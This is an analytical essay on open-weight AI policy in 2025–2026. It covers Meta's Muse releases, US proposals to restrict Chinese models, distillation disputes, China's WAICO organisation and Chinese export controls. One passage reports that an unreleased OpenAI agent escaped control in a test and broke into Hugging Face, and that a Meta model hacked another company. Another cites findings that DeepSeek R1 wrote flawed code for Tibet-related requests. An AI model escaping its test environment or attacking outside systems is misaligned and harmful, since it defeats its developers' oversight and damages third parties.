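While Chinese companies were starting to publish their best models in 2025, Meta, the American company that had praised openness most, was preparing to close some of its own. On 30 July, a week after the White House recommended encouraging open weights, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that is more capable than people and would help each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that the world should share the benefits as broadly as possible, but that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (Bellan, 2025) took this as a sign that Meta was changing its policy.

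Zuckerberg did not break a promise by holding back. He had told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities made release irresponsible, and in the new letter he gave safety as his reason. But Meta's commercial position was also changing.

### Meta sells access

In his 2024 letter on open source, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could publish its models because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. After Llama 4 disappointed developers, Meta spent heavily on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and brought in Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without open weights. It powered Meta's assistant, and few people could use it outside the company's own products, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include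 new open-source models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

Meta then sold the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, through its own API. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta's nearest rivals charge $25 to $50 per million output tokens, and Meta charges a fraction of that. Zuckerberg called other companies' prices "very extreme". Meta can charge less because advertising pays for its research and computers.

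A low price gives Meta much of what it used to gain from a free model, by putting pressure on rivals' margins and attracting developers to its tools. Meta also keeps control, since it can later raise the price or close an account, which it could not do once someone had downloaded Llama.

### Kimi K3 and the measures weighed in Washington

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, including 896 groups called experts, but it uses only 16 of these groups for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Moonshot said that K3 beat every competitor except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手*, 2026).

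Four days later the American news site Axios reported that some officials in the Trump administration wanted to revive plans to restrict Chinese models. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, describes several measures that officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, an export blacklist, and circulated a draft rule based on its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office discussed publishing warnings. The White House considered an executive order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for any incident.

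Officials who feared that heavy regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans in 2025. By July 2026 some of them had left, including Sriram Krishnan, who had promoted the "American AI stack" in New Delhi. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists restrictions on government purchasing as another option and reports that officials were looking for ways to discourage use of Chinese models without banning them outright.

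| Measure | Who would have to obey | Likely effect on an American company that already runs a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Security warning | Nobody | Its lawyers and insurers would start to ask questions |
| Purchasing rule | Companies that sell to the government | It would have to replace the model or give up government contracts |
| Order on hosting | Companies that host the models | Cloud providers would probably drop the model, and a company with its own servers would carry the liability |
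| Supply-chain rule | Depends on the final text | It might have to stop, though officials would struggle to find out whether it had |
| Entity List | Anyone exporting to the laboratory | It would probably cut contact with the laboratory and might keep its copy |

The Entity List is an odd tool for this purpose, because it mainly controls what Americans send to a company, while the worry about Kimi K3 was what Americans were taking from its developer. A listing could still deter people from things it didn't prohibit. After Washington restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American engineers held back in standards meetings where they were probably free to speak. A person close to the administration told Axios that even partial measures would have a similar chilling effect on companies that rely on Chinese models.

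No measure could do much to stop individuals from using Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) explains that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. A ban would still affect anyone who rents a model from Amazon or Microsoft, because officials can easily find the large hosts. It would therefore most affect small businesses that can't afford their own servers, and the Axios report acknowledged that they lacked a cheap and mature American alternative.

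Whether a ban makes sense depends on which danger it is supposed to prevent. One danger is that a Chinese developer has trained a model to write flawed code for certain customers. This is a reasonable worry, because nobody can inspect a model's weights and rule it out, and a purchasing rule protects the agencies that obey it even if the model spreads elsewhere. An American ban would do little to stop criminals from using the model to attack American companies, because they could download it anyway, and the companies would lose a tool they might have used in their defence.

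A commentary published in late July, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), makes the second point and adds that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage talks with Beijing about AI safety. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that the idea of a ban also started an argument within Silicon Valley. In Beijing, the Global Times quoted Chinese experts who said that the plans showed American anxiety about losing technological dominance (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). China itself keeps several American AI services out of its market.

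### Who signed the letter, and what they sell

On 24 July a group of American technology companies published a three-page letter that called on Washington to build a "strong, open ecosystem" and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signers said such restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Microsoft also signed and published the letter, and many others soon added their names.

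| Company | What it did | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed the letter | Sells chips to most people who run or train open models, whatever country the models come from |
| Microsoft | Signed and published the letter | Rents out computers to run open models, but also owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Meta | Signed the letter | Wants cheap models for its apps and more developers on its tools, and trails OpenAI and Anthropic |
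| Palantir | Signed the letter | Sells software that runs on other companies' models, so cheaper models lower its costs |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Lobbied for help against distillation | Sell access to closed models, which cheap open ones undercut |

Microsoft's signature is a little more informative than Nvidia's. A ban on Chinese models would cost Nvidia sales, so its position was predictable. Microsoft would lose some hosting business, but it signed even though it might recover part of that loss through OpenAI.

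David Sacks, a technology investor and outside adviser to the White House, wrote on X that two leading closed-model laboratories already formed a duopoly by revenue and were trying to use the government to eliminate open-source competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that a leading laboratory or its allies brought the administration a new proposal to restrict open models every three to five months. That may be true, but it rests on one person's word. The lobbying over distillation is better documented. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the government for help with it. A company can want that help without wanting a ban on open models, although both would protect its sales.

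Sacks's argument about motives doesn't apply to people who warn about open models but have nothing to sell, such as Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Aguirre wants governments to pause all development of advanced AI, which would stop OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Moonshot and Meta.

### Zuckerberg's essay

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it had trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. The model can run on a computer with a single graphics card, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Hugging Face (2026) recommended it for coding, document analysis and other work that people want to keep on their own machines. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of Llama's special restrictions. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the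 programmer Simon Willison welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

On the same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. It argues that because people disagree about what is good, any single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', and no amount of technical work could make it benevolent to everybody. Zuckerberg concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and companies have powerful AI and check one another. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

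The example works because a court has two sides, a judge and rules that both sides must follow, all of which hacking lacks. An attacker needs only one weakness and can choose when to strike, while a hospital has to protect every system, often including equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. That is probably true of large companies and governments in the long run, but it is less reassuring for a small hospital. He therefore also wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can start repairing important systems before the models reach the public.

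He is more tentative about biological weapons. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and seldom have, and he recommends controlling physical materials because they are easier to police than knowledge. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". A company can quickly change a model it serves from its own computers, but once it has published the weights, it can only make a different choice about the next model.

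The essay is also less about open weights than its reputation suggests. Most of its practical part describes personal agents that Meta would run for billions of people, with a free version and an auction for those who want more computing power. Users would depend on Meta, which would itself hold a great deal of power. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, made a similar complaint. He said that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Lane wanted support for open-source AI that did not depend on corporate interests.

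Zuckerberg's requests to Washington fit Meta's needs closely. He asked the government to ease rules on training data, which he said held back American companies more than foreign ones, while Meta was facing lawsuits over its data. He asked it not to restrict foreign open models, whose outputs Meta and everyone else can often use for training. He also wanted to keep export controls on chips, because they slow foreign laboratories. He could defend each request on its merits, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he presented lower barriers as a way to compete with China. Together, though, the requests would keep Chinese models available to American developers while making it harder for Chinese companies to build the next ones.

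Zuckerberg offered one restraint on himself. Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. He had previously been able to decide alone. The restraint is weaker than it sounds, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who refuse him.

### What Meta published in October

News reports differed on what else Meta had promised on 10 August. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the company would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that it would open the weights of "a version" of that model. Chan and Ortutay wrote only that developers would get a way to access the model.

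Axios had the most accurate wording. On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised model. But Meta had given it extra safety training, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so the public files differ from the model that Meta had been serving to customers. The change is reasonable in principle, since Meta cannot correct the files later, but a researcher who studies the download is not studying quite the same model.

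| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Not published | Use through Meta's products |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Published | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Not published by mid-October | Use through Meta |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Not published | Use through Meta |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Published | Meta's own licence, free for "many developers" |

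The "coming weeks" mentioned in August lasted more than nine weeks, and by then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it launched Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Wang said that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of both safety and capability, but would keep releasing good open ones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

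Five weeks earlier Zuckerberg had told a podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them, which Constantin calls close to the opposite of Wang's policy. The two statements are consistent if "release" means letting people use a model, as Meta does with Wonder. But in that sense OpenAI and Anthropic also release models, and Zuckerberg's criticism applies only to the ones they keep entirely to themselves. The essay had promised only "some" open-source models, and Meta delivered two.

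Meta had no obvious lead to protect by closing Wonder. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. Meta also called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which left Chinese models out of the comparison.

The model is still a substantial gift. Meta says it runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its files take 816 gigabytes, so they fit, whereas Kimi K3 would need six such machines. The computers must read about 42 gigabytes to produce each token, and the memory can deliver 1.2 terabytes a second. If the two machines take turns, they can therefore produce at most about 28 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A law firm with a few thousand confidential documents could do useful work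 with the model without sending any data to anyone else.

Muse Spark Open's licence resembles Llama's more than Glimmer's. Meta describes it as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, but presumably not all, use the model for free. Constantin writes that the EU's open-source exemption rewards Meta's split between open and closed models. This fits Glimmer, whose licence is plainly open. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some companies to ask permission because of their size, and a licence that charges some users would also fail.

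### Distillation

Distillation had caused trouble between American and Chinese companies well before Kimi K3, because collecting a stronger model's answers is much cheaper than discovering good ones by trial and error. A million worked solutions to programming problems, each 2,000 tokens long, total two billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $50,000, less than a hundredth of the reported cost of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3.

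The accusations became more official during 2026. Early in the year Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Chan and Ortutay. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had led the American delegation in New Delhi, said that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3 and had trained it on Nvidia chips that American rules barred the company from using. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

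Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so a customer who uses their models to build a competitor may be breaking a contract. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had closed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

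The second account seems more likely. A developer can use a closed model's answers to teach another model how to solve problems, but can learn little from them about how to run a model cheaply, which Chinese companies have been especially good at. Moonshot says Kimi K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, and DeepSeek has published code for some of its techniques. Distillation also works best for catching up, and a company that relies mostly on it will usually stay a few months behind its rivals, which is roughly where the Chinese companies were.

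Zuckerberg agreed with the Chinese officials on the principle, though not on China. He wrote in the essay that it was important to protect the idea that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and that the United States could not lead in open source if it restricted itself. Meta took a different view when others wanted to copy its model, and until July 2024 its Llama licences banned using the model's outputs to improve other models. OpenAI and Anthropic may have a better moral case than Meta's essay allows, since they paid for the research and sold the answers on stated conditions. But they also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and authors have sued them for it.

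If Washington managed to stop distillation, the free Chinese models that a developer in Jakarta uses would probably improve more slowly. Protecting American companies' revenue would then indirectly hurt that developer. If nobody stops it, the companies that do the most expensive research may recover less of the cost, and they have more reason to keep their best models to themselves.

### How far behind, and how dangerous

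The argument over safety depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap as the time between the first closed model reaching a certain test score and an open model matching it. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). American news reports after Kimi K3's release had also said the overall gap might be a matter of months.

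Defenders have until open models catch up to fix the flaws that closed models can find. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software. Its developer can refuse suspicious requests and close the accounts of people who make them. Epoch's estimate implies that by July or August anyone could download a model of similar ability and remove its refusals. A hospital that needs four months to repair the flaw has enough time if it starts at once, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years would still be vulnerable.

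A delay measured this way covers only released models and omits stronger ones that laboratories have not yet offered to anyone. And a score on a hacking test does not measure damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the same point about earlier models when they asked for evidence of marginal risk.

An American ban on using Chinese models would not lengthen the delay, because criminals in other countries would ignore it. Chip controls and rules against distillation might, because they could slow the companies that build the models. An official whose real concern was hacking would therefore care more about those measures than about the Entity List.

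In July an unreleased OpenAI agent got out of control during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, where most open models are stored. Hugging Face later said that it had used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Zhipu, in its defence, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*. Zuckerberg's essay cites the episode as evidence for open models. It is good evidence that defenders use them and that keeping a model closed doesn't make it harmless, but much weaker evidence of what attackers would do with open models. The break-in happened because a developer lost control of its own experiment, a danger that exists before anyone decides whether to publish a model. Meta had the same problem shortly before the essay appeared, when one of its models hacked another company, as Aguirre pointed out to reporters.

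Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework and showed strong safeguards. Researchers removed similar safeguards from Llama 2 cheaply, so it would be more useful to know how the new model behaves after someone has spent a few thousand dollars trying to remove its safeguards.

### The offer to Europe

The US government gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models whose weights they could download. In June 2026 it briefly restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's models, covering citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. A German manufacturer that had built its design software around one of those models would have learned that a foreign government could make its supplier cut it off.

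Chinese and American companies both tried to use this. In early October Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Wang said a week later that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that those models should be American. Alibaba rents out computing power and has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed, and Meta had just closed Muse Wonder. The open models that each company offered Europe as a route to independence were therefore not its best.

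Europeans could reasonably accept both offers, and a company that keeps copies of models from two countries depends less on either. But those copies don't guarantee access to future models. On 16 October, the day after Meta published Muse Spark Open, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that would also give Beijing a say over that access.

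## China's new AI organisation and its export controls, 2025 to December 2026

By the time China's commerce ministry proposed those controls, the government had spent almost fifteen months building an international organisation to share AI more widely. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. Its aim was "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance of AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the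 Establishment* (2026).

### Votes, money and the open-source clause

WAICO gives every member one vote. Its Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, calculates that 13 countries could pass a proposal if all 29 signatories joined. The number should be 14, since the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 is a little over 13. If all 37 countries that had signed by early August joined, the quorum would be 25 and 17 votes would be enough. Abstentions could lower the number of votes needed in both cases.

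China therefore has one vote in 37 in WAICO and no veto. Comsat, the American company that ran Intelsat, began with 61 per cent of the votes there. China holds about 26 per cent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded a decade ago, and that is enough to block the largest decisions. Of the three organisations, WAICO gives its leading member the smallest share of the votes.

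The WAICO agreement takes effect as soon as three countries ratify it. Two members would then make a quorum, and if only two attended, both would have to agree unless one abstained. Magliveras fears that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. That would end once more countries ratified, but by then the first members could have chosen a chairperson, adopted the financial rules and set the scale of dues. Later members would need a two-thirds majority to undo any of these decisions.

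Under Article 9, members pay annual dues based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, and the Council may make allowance for poor countries. WAICO may also accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn income from projects. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's purposes. Alex He expects China to pay for much of the training and infrastructure.

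Suppose dues bring in $10 million a year and China offers another $90 million for training centres that run on Chinese cloud services. Any member may vote against the offer, but a government that wants its officials trained has little reason to. If the offer passes, nine-tenths of WAICO's budget comes from China, which has only one vote. Large donors have this sort of influence in most international organisations, and the United States has used it at the UN for decades. China will also host WAICO, which has its seat in Shanghai.

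The agreement's broad purposes, set out in Article 2, are to make AI available to all, narrow the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't, deal with its risks, and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for its development. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its tasks, which include aligning members' rules and technical standards and matching members that need AI with members that can supply it. The matching should suit China, which has most of the suppliers.

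Only one clause concerns open models, under which WAICO is to encourage "joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem". It does not require anyone to publish anything, so a member would comply even if its companies kept every model closed. Governments could not promise much more, since companies own the leading models in most member countries, including China.

### The signatories and the absentees

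SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists the 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Five of the eight latecomers (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed together on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

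| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville) | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
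| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese state centre estimates that these countries account for nearly half of the world's land and population. The share is closer to two-fifths for both, and more than 40 per cent of those people live in China. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the signing, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of the delegations had not signed.

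The rank of the officials each government sent is one clue to how much it wanted WAICO. Pakistan and Laos sent deputy prime ministers who are also their foreign ministers. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who runs a ministry of artificial intelligence, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia an official from President Putin's executive office. Brunei and Togo sent the ministers in charge of communications and digital policy. Iran and Sudan relied on their ambassadors in Beijing, and Vietnam, which has a long-running territorial dispute with China, on a chargé d'affaires. Most of these officials work on the economy, technology or foreign affairs, so their governments probably see WAICO as a source of trade and training as much as a place to write rules.

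Signing also commits a government to little. Members can leave with a year's notice, and they don't have to give up their ties elsewhere. Kenya had backed Microsoft and G42's failed data-centre project. Malaysian officials had retreated within a day from a plan to use Huawei's chips. Georgia was among the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, and it signed WAICO's agreement too. These cases fit Basu's finding that developing countries take Chinese training without adopting Beijing's programme as a whole. Uganda, which owes its national network to Huawei and Eximbank, is not on the list.

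No G7 or EU country signed. Magliveras thinks Europeans don't need WAICO because they have their own law, and that its promoters were not aiming at the West. Alex He says Western governments stayed out because they prefer smaller groups of countries with similar values. Washington objects to global governance of AI, whoever organises it. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines also did not sign, nor did four of the eleven BRICS members (India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). India had its own summit and its own charter on sharing AI to promote, and has been wary of Chinese technology since it began banning Chinese apps in 2020.

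Membership is open to all states, but the Council must approve each application. In practice this excludes Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, because every country that signed recognises Beijing. A similar rule at Intelsat once excluded Beijing in favour of Taiwan.

### WAICO and the UN

Chinese officials present WAICO as supporting the UN. Caixin Global (2026) describes it more exactly as an independent body outside the UN system, and links it to Beijing's ambition to lead in AI standards and infrastructure. The UN has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can't make binding rules. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. Article 3 commits WAICO to promoting convergence with the UN's work. China's appeal to poorer countries rests partly on this commitment, since all of them have a seat at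 the UN but few attended the Bletchley Park summit. Magliveras argues that if WAICO did write binding rules, the UN would find it hard to exclude it from the Dialogue.

Objections from the United States and its allies stopped New IP, Huawei's plan for a new internet protocol, at the ITU, which works by consensus. None of those governments belongs to WAICO, where two-thirds of those voting can settle a matter. A Chinese proposal on how to test AI in hospitals, for example, might therefore pass easily. It would have less authority than an ITU standard, because trade rules favour international standards reached by consensus. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards. Much will depend on whether members write WAICO's standards into their purchasing rules. The American government did this for OSI, without much success.

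### What Xi said about open source

In a speech the day after the signing, Xi said that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", in Webster's translation. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, some people took this line as proof that China was increasing its support for open weights, whatever the risks. Alex He, however, wrote that neither the speech nor the conference statement nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models.

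Xi's wording supports Alex He's argument. Xi used the verb "encourage" when discussing open source, but didn't say who would publish what, or until when. In the same speech, Xi specifically promised 5,000 training places over five years. The line about open source was part of the first of four "views" Xi presented. The second was about security and keeping AI controllable, and Xi closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control.

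Webster points out that the line has precedents. The phrase "open source and openness" appeared in China's national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed, and referred to open-source software and sharing technology across industries. Xi had paired development with security even earlier, declaring in 2014 that each depends on the other, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require the state to give them equal weight. Webster concludes that the government has embraced open models but has not yet decided how to balance them against control. Officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably found the risks of those models acceptable.

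The training promise comes to 1,000 places a year. The Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, has more than 130 members, so an even split would give each seven or eight places. That could matter in a small ministry with two people who understand AI, but it won't change a country's workforce. Xi also promised to set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups, including BRICS, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These pledges are too new to judge. A month after the signing, WAICO was still settling its leadership.

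### The offer to BRICS

Two months later, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed the "open source and inclusive AI initiative". Some reports say that China offered the members an open-source AI "zone" and others a "community", which is the word in the official English text of the speech. The difference matters a little, because a zone suggests a territory or a set of special rules, with its own tariffs or licences, while a community may be only a website where developers share models and talk.

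The summit let China put its case to India and the three other BRICS members that had stayed out of WAICO. In October, the commerce ministry gave them a reason to reconsider. Explaining its export controls, it promised "more convenience and support" for technology that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together, as 谢 and 黄 reported. Its answers did not offer the same to BRICS members, so Brazil, which belongs to both groups, qualifies but India does not.

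### Political limits inside the models

Whatever China shares through these bodies, its models come with its political rules. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must follow the government's view of "core socialist values". Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, a service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a test list of those it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent on a list of those it should.

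These rules cover services inside China, but training one model is cheaper than training two, so companies that sell both at home and abroad give users elsewhere many of the same refusals. Some censorship happens in a filter around the model, which can delete an answer on the DeepSeek app while the user is reading it. People who download the weights avoid the filter, but the weights still contain the censorship that comes from training the model on approved answers.

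In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone can check by asking an open model the same questions. That November the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote seriously flawed code in about 19 per cent of cases, but in about 27 per cent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

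Open weights let others retrain a model to reduce its censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that China censors, and published the result as R1 1776. A newspaper in Nairobi could use that version, but it could not retrain a closed American model to remove refusals based on rules that a company in California wrote. However, Perplexity could correct only for topics it had thought of, and the work must be repeated for every new Chinese model.

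Webster doubts that political dissent would lead China to ban the publication of model weights, because Chinese internet users have to identify themselves and officials watch the platforms where dissent could reach large numbers of people. Running the best models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars of hardware. Webster thinks hacking is more likely to change officials' minds. American and British government testers judged the best recent Chinese models to be well behind on offensive cyber abilities, so the models may not yet be capable enough to prompt that change.

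### The controls proposed in October

In July, the month that WAICO's founders met, Reuters reported (as cited by AsiaOne) that the Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The consultancy Trivium China commented that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States.

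China's commerce and science ministries published the draft on 16 October as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Exporting 14 of the 40 would be prohibited, and exporting the other 26 would require a licence.

The prohibited AI technologies include software that generates and mutates malicious code by itself. They also include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI tools that help find software flaws would be restricted. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export.

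Controls on restricted models apply only when the technology itself leaves China. A foreigner who queries a model on a Chinese company's machines receives answers but no technology, so the controls don't apply. They do apply when the company installs the model on a foreign customer's servers, because the customer then receives the weights.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
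|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Lets others use a model that is already public | Outside the controls |

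The ministry says that an automatic licence will let companies export almost as soon as they file. An ordinary licence can take nine weeks of official review, and officials may refuse it. Under China's existing rules on technology exports, they have up to 30 working days to give preliminary approval, which a company needs before it can negotiate seriously or sign a contract, and then up to 15 more to issue the licence.

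The effect depends on which model a customer wants. Suppose a bank in Karachi wants a Chinese model to read loan applications that it can't legally send abroad. It can download an open model immediately, without paperwork. If it wants a stronger, closed model, using the API would break privacy rules, so it would have to ask the developer to install the model in Karachi and wait for Beijing's approval. Pakistan has signed WAICO's agreement, so the bank might get the extra "convenience", but only if officials count its use of the model as capacity-building.

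The draft also gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their models. Once a company releases a model as open source, the technology is public, and the company can install it on servers anywhere without further permission. Publishing is the fastest legal way to get a restricted model onto a customer's machines, provided the model is not on the prohibited list.

### Registration, and two early cases

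Licensing will begin when the final catalogue takes effect. In the meantime, the ministries have required exporters to register since 16 October. Anyone who transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner must first enter details on a ministry website, including the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they must register exports they had started but not finished, according to the ministry's answers to reporters on CCTV News (2026).

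The rule on changes of control has an obvious precedent. Alex He notes that Meta had to cancel a $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, and sees this as one sign that Beijing means to protect its technology.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) overstates this by calling it an approval, because the announcement describes a record of exports and gives officials no explicit power to refuse one. Foreigners had already been using DeepSeek's models for nearly two years, so this was not the first time the company was allowed to operate abroad. The report shows that two well-known companies registered quickly and that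 state media wanted people to know. A small company with an unusually capable model might have a different experience.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. The registration duty has no fixed end date and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### Security policy and the power to close

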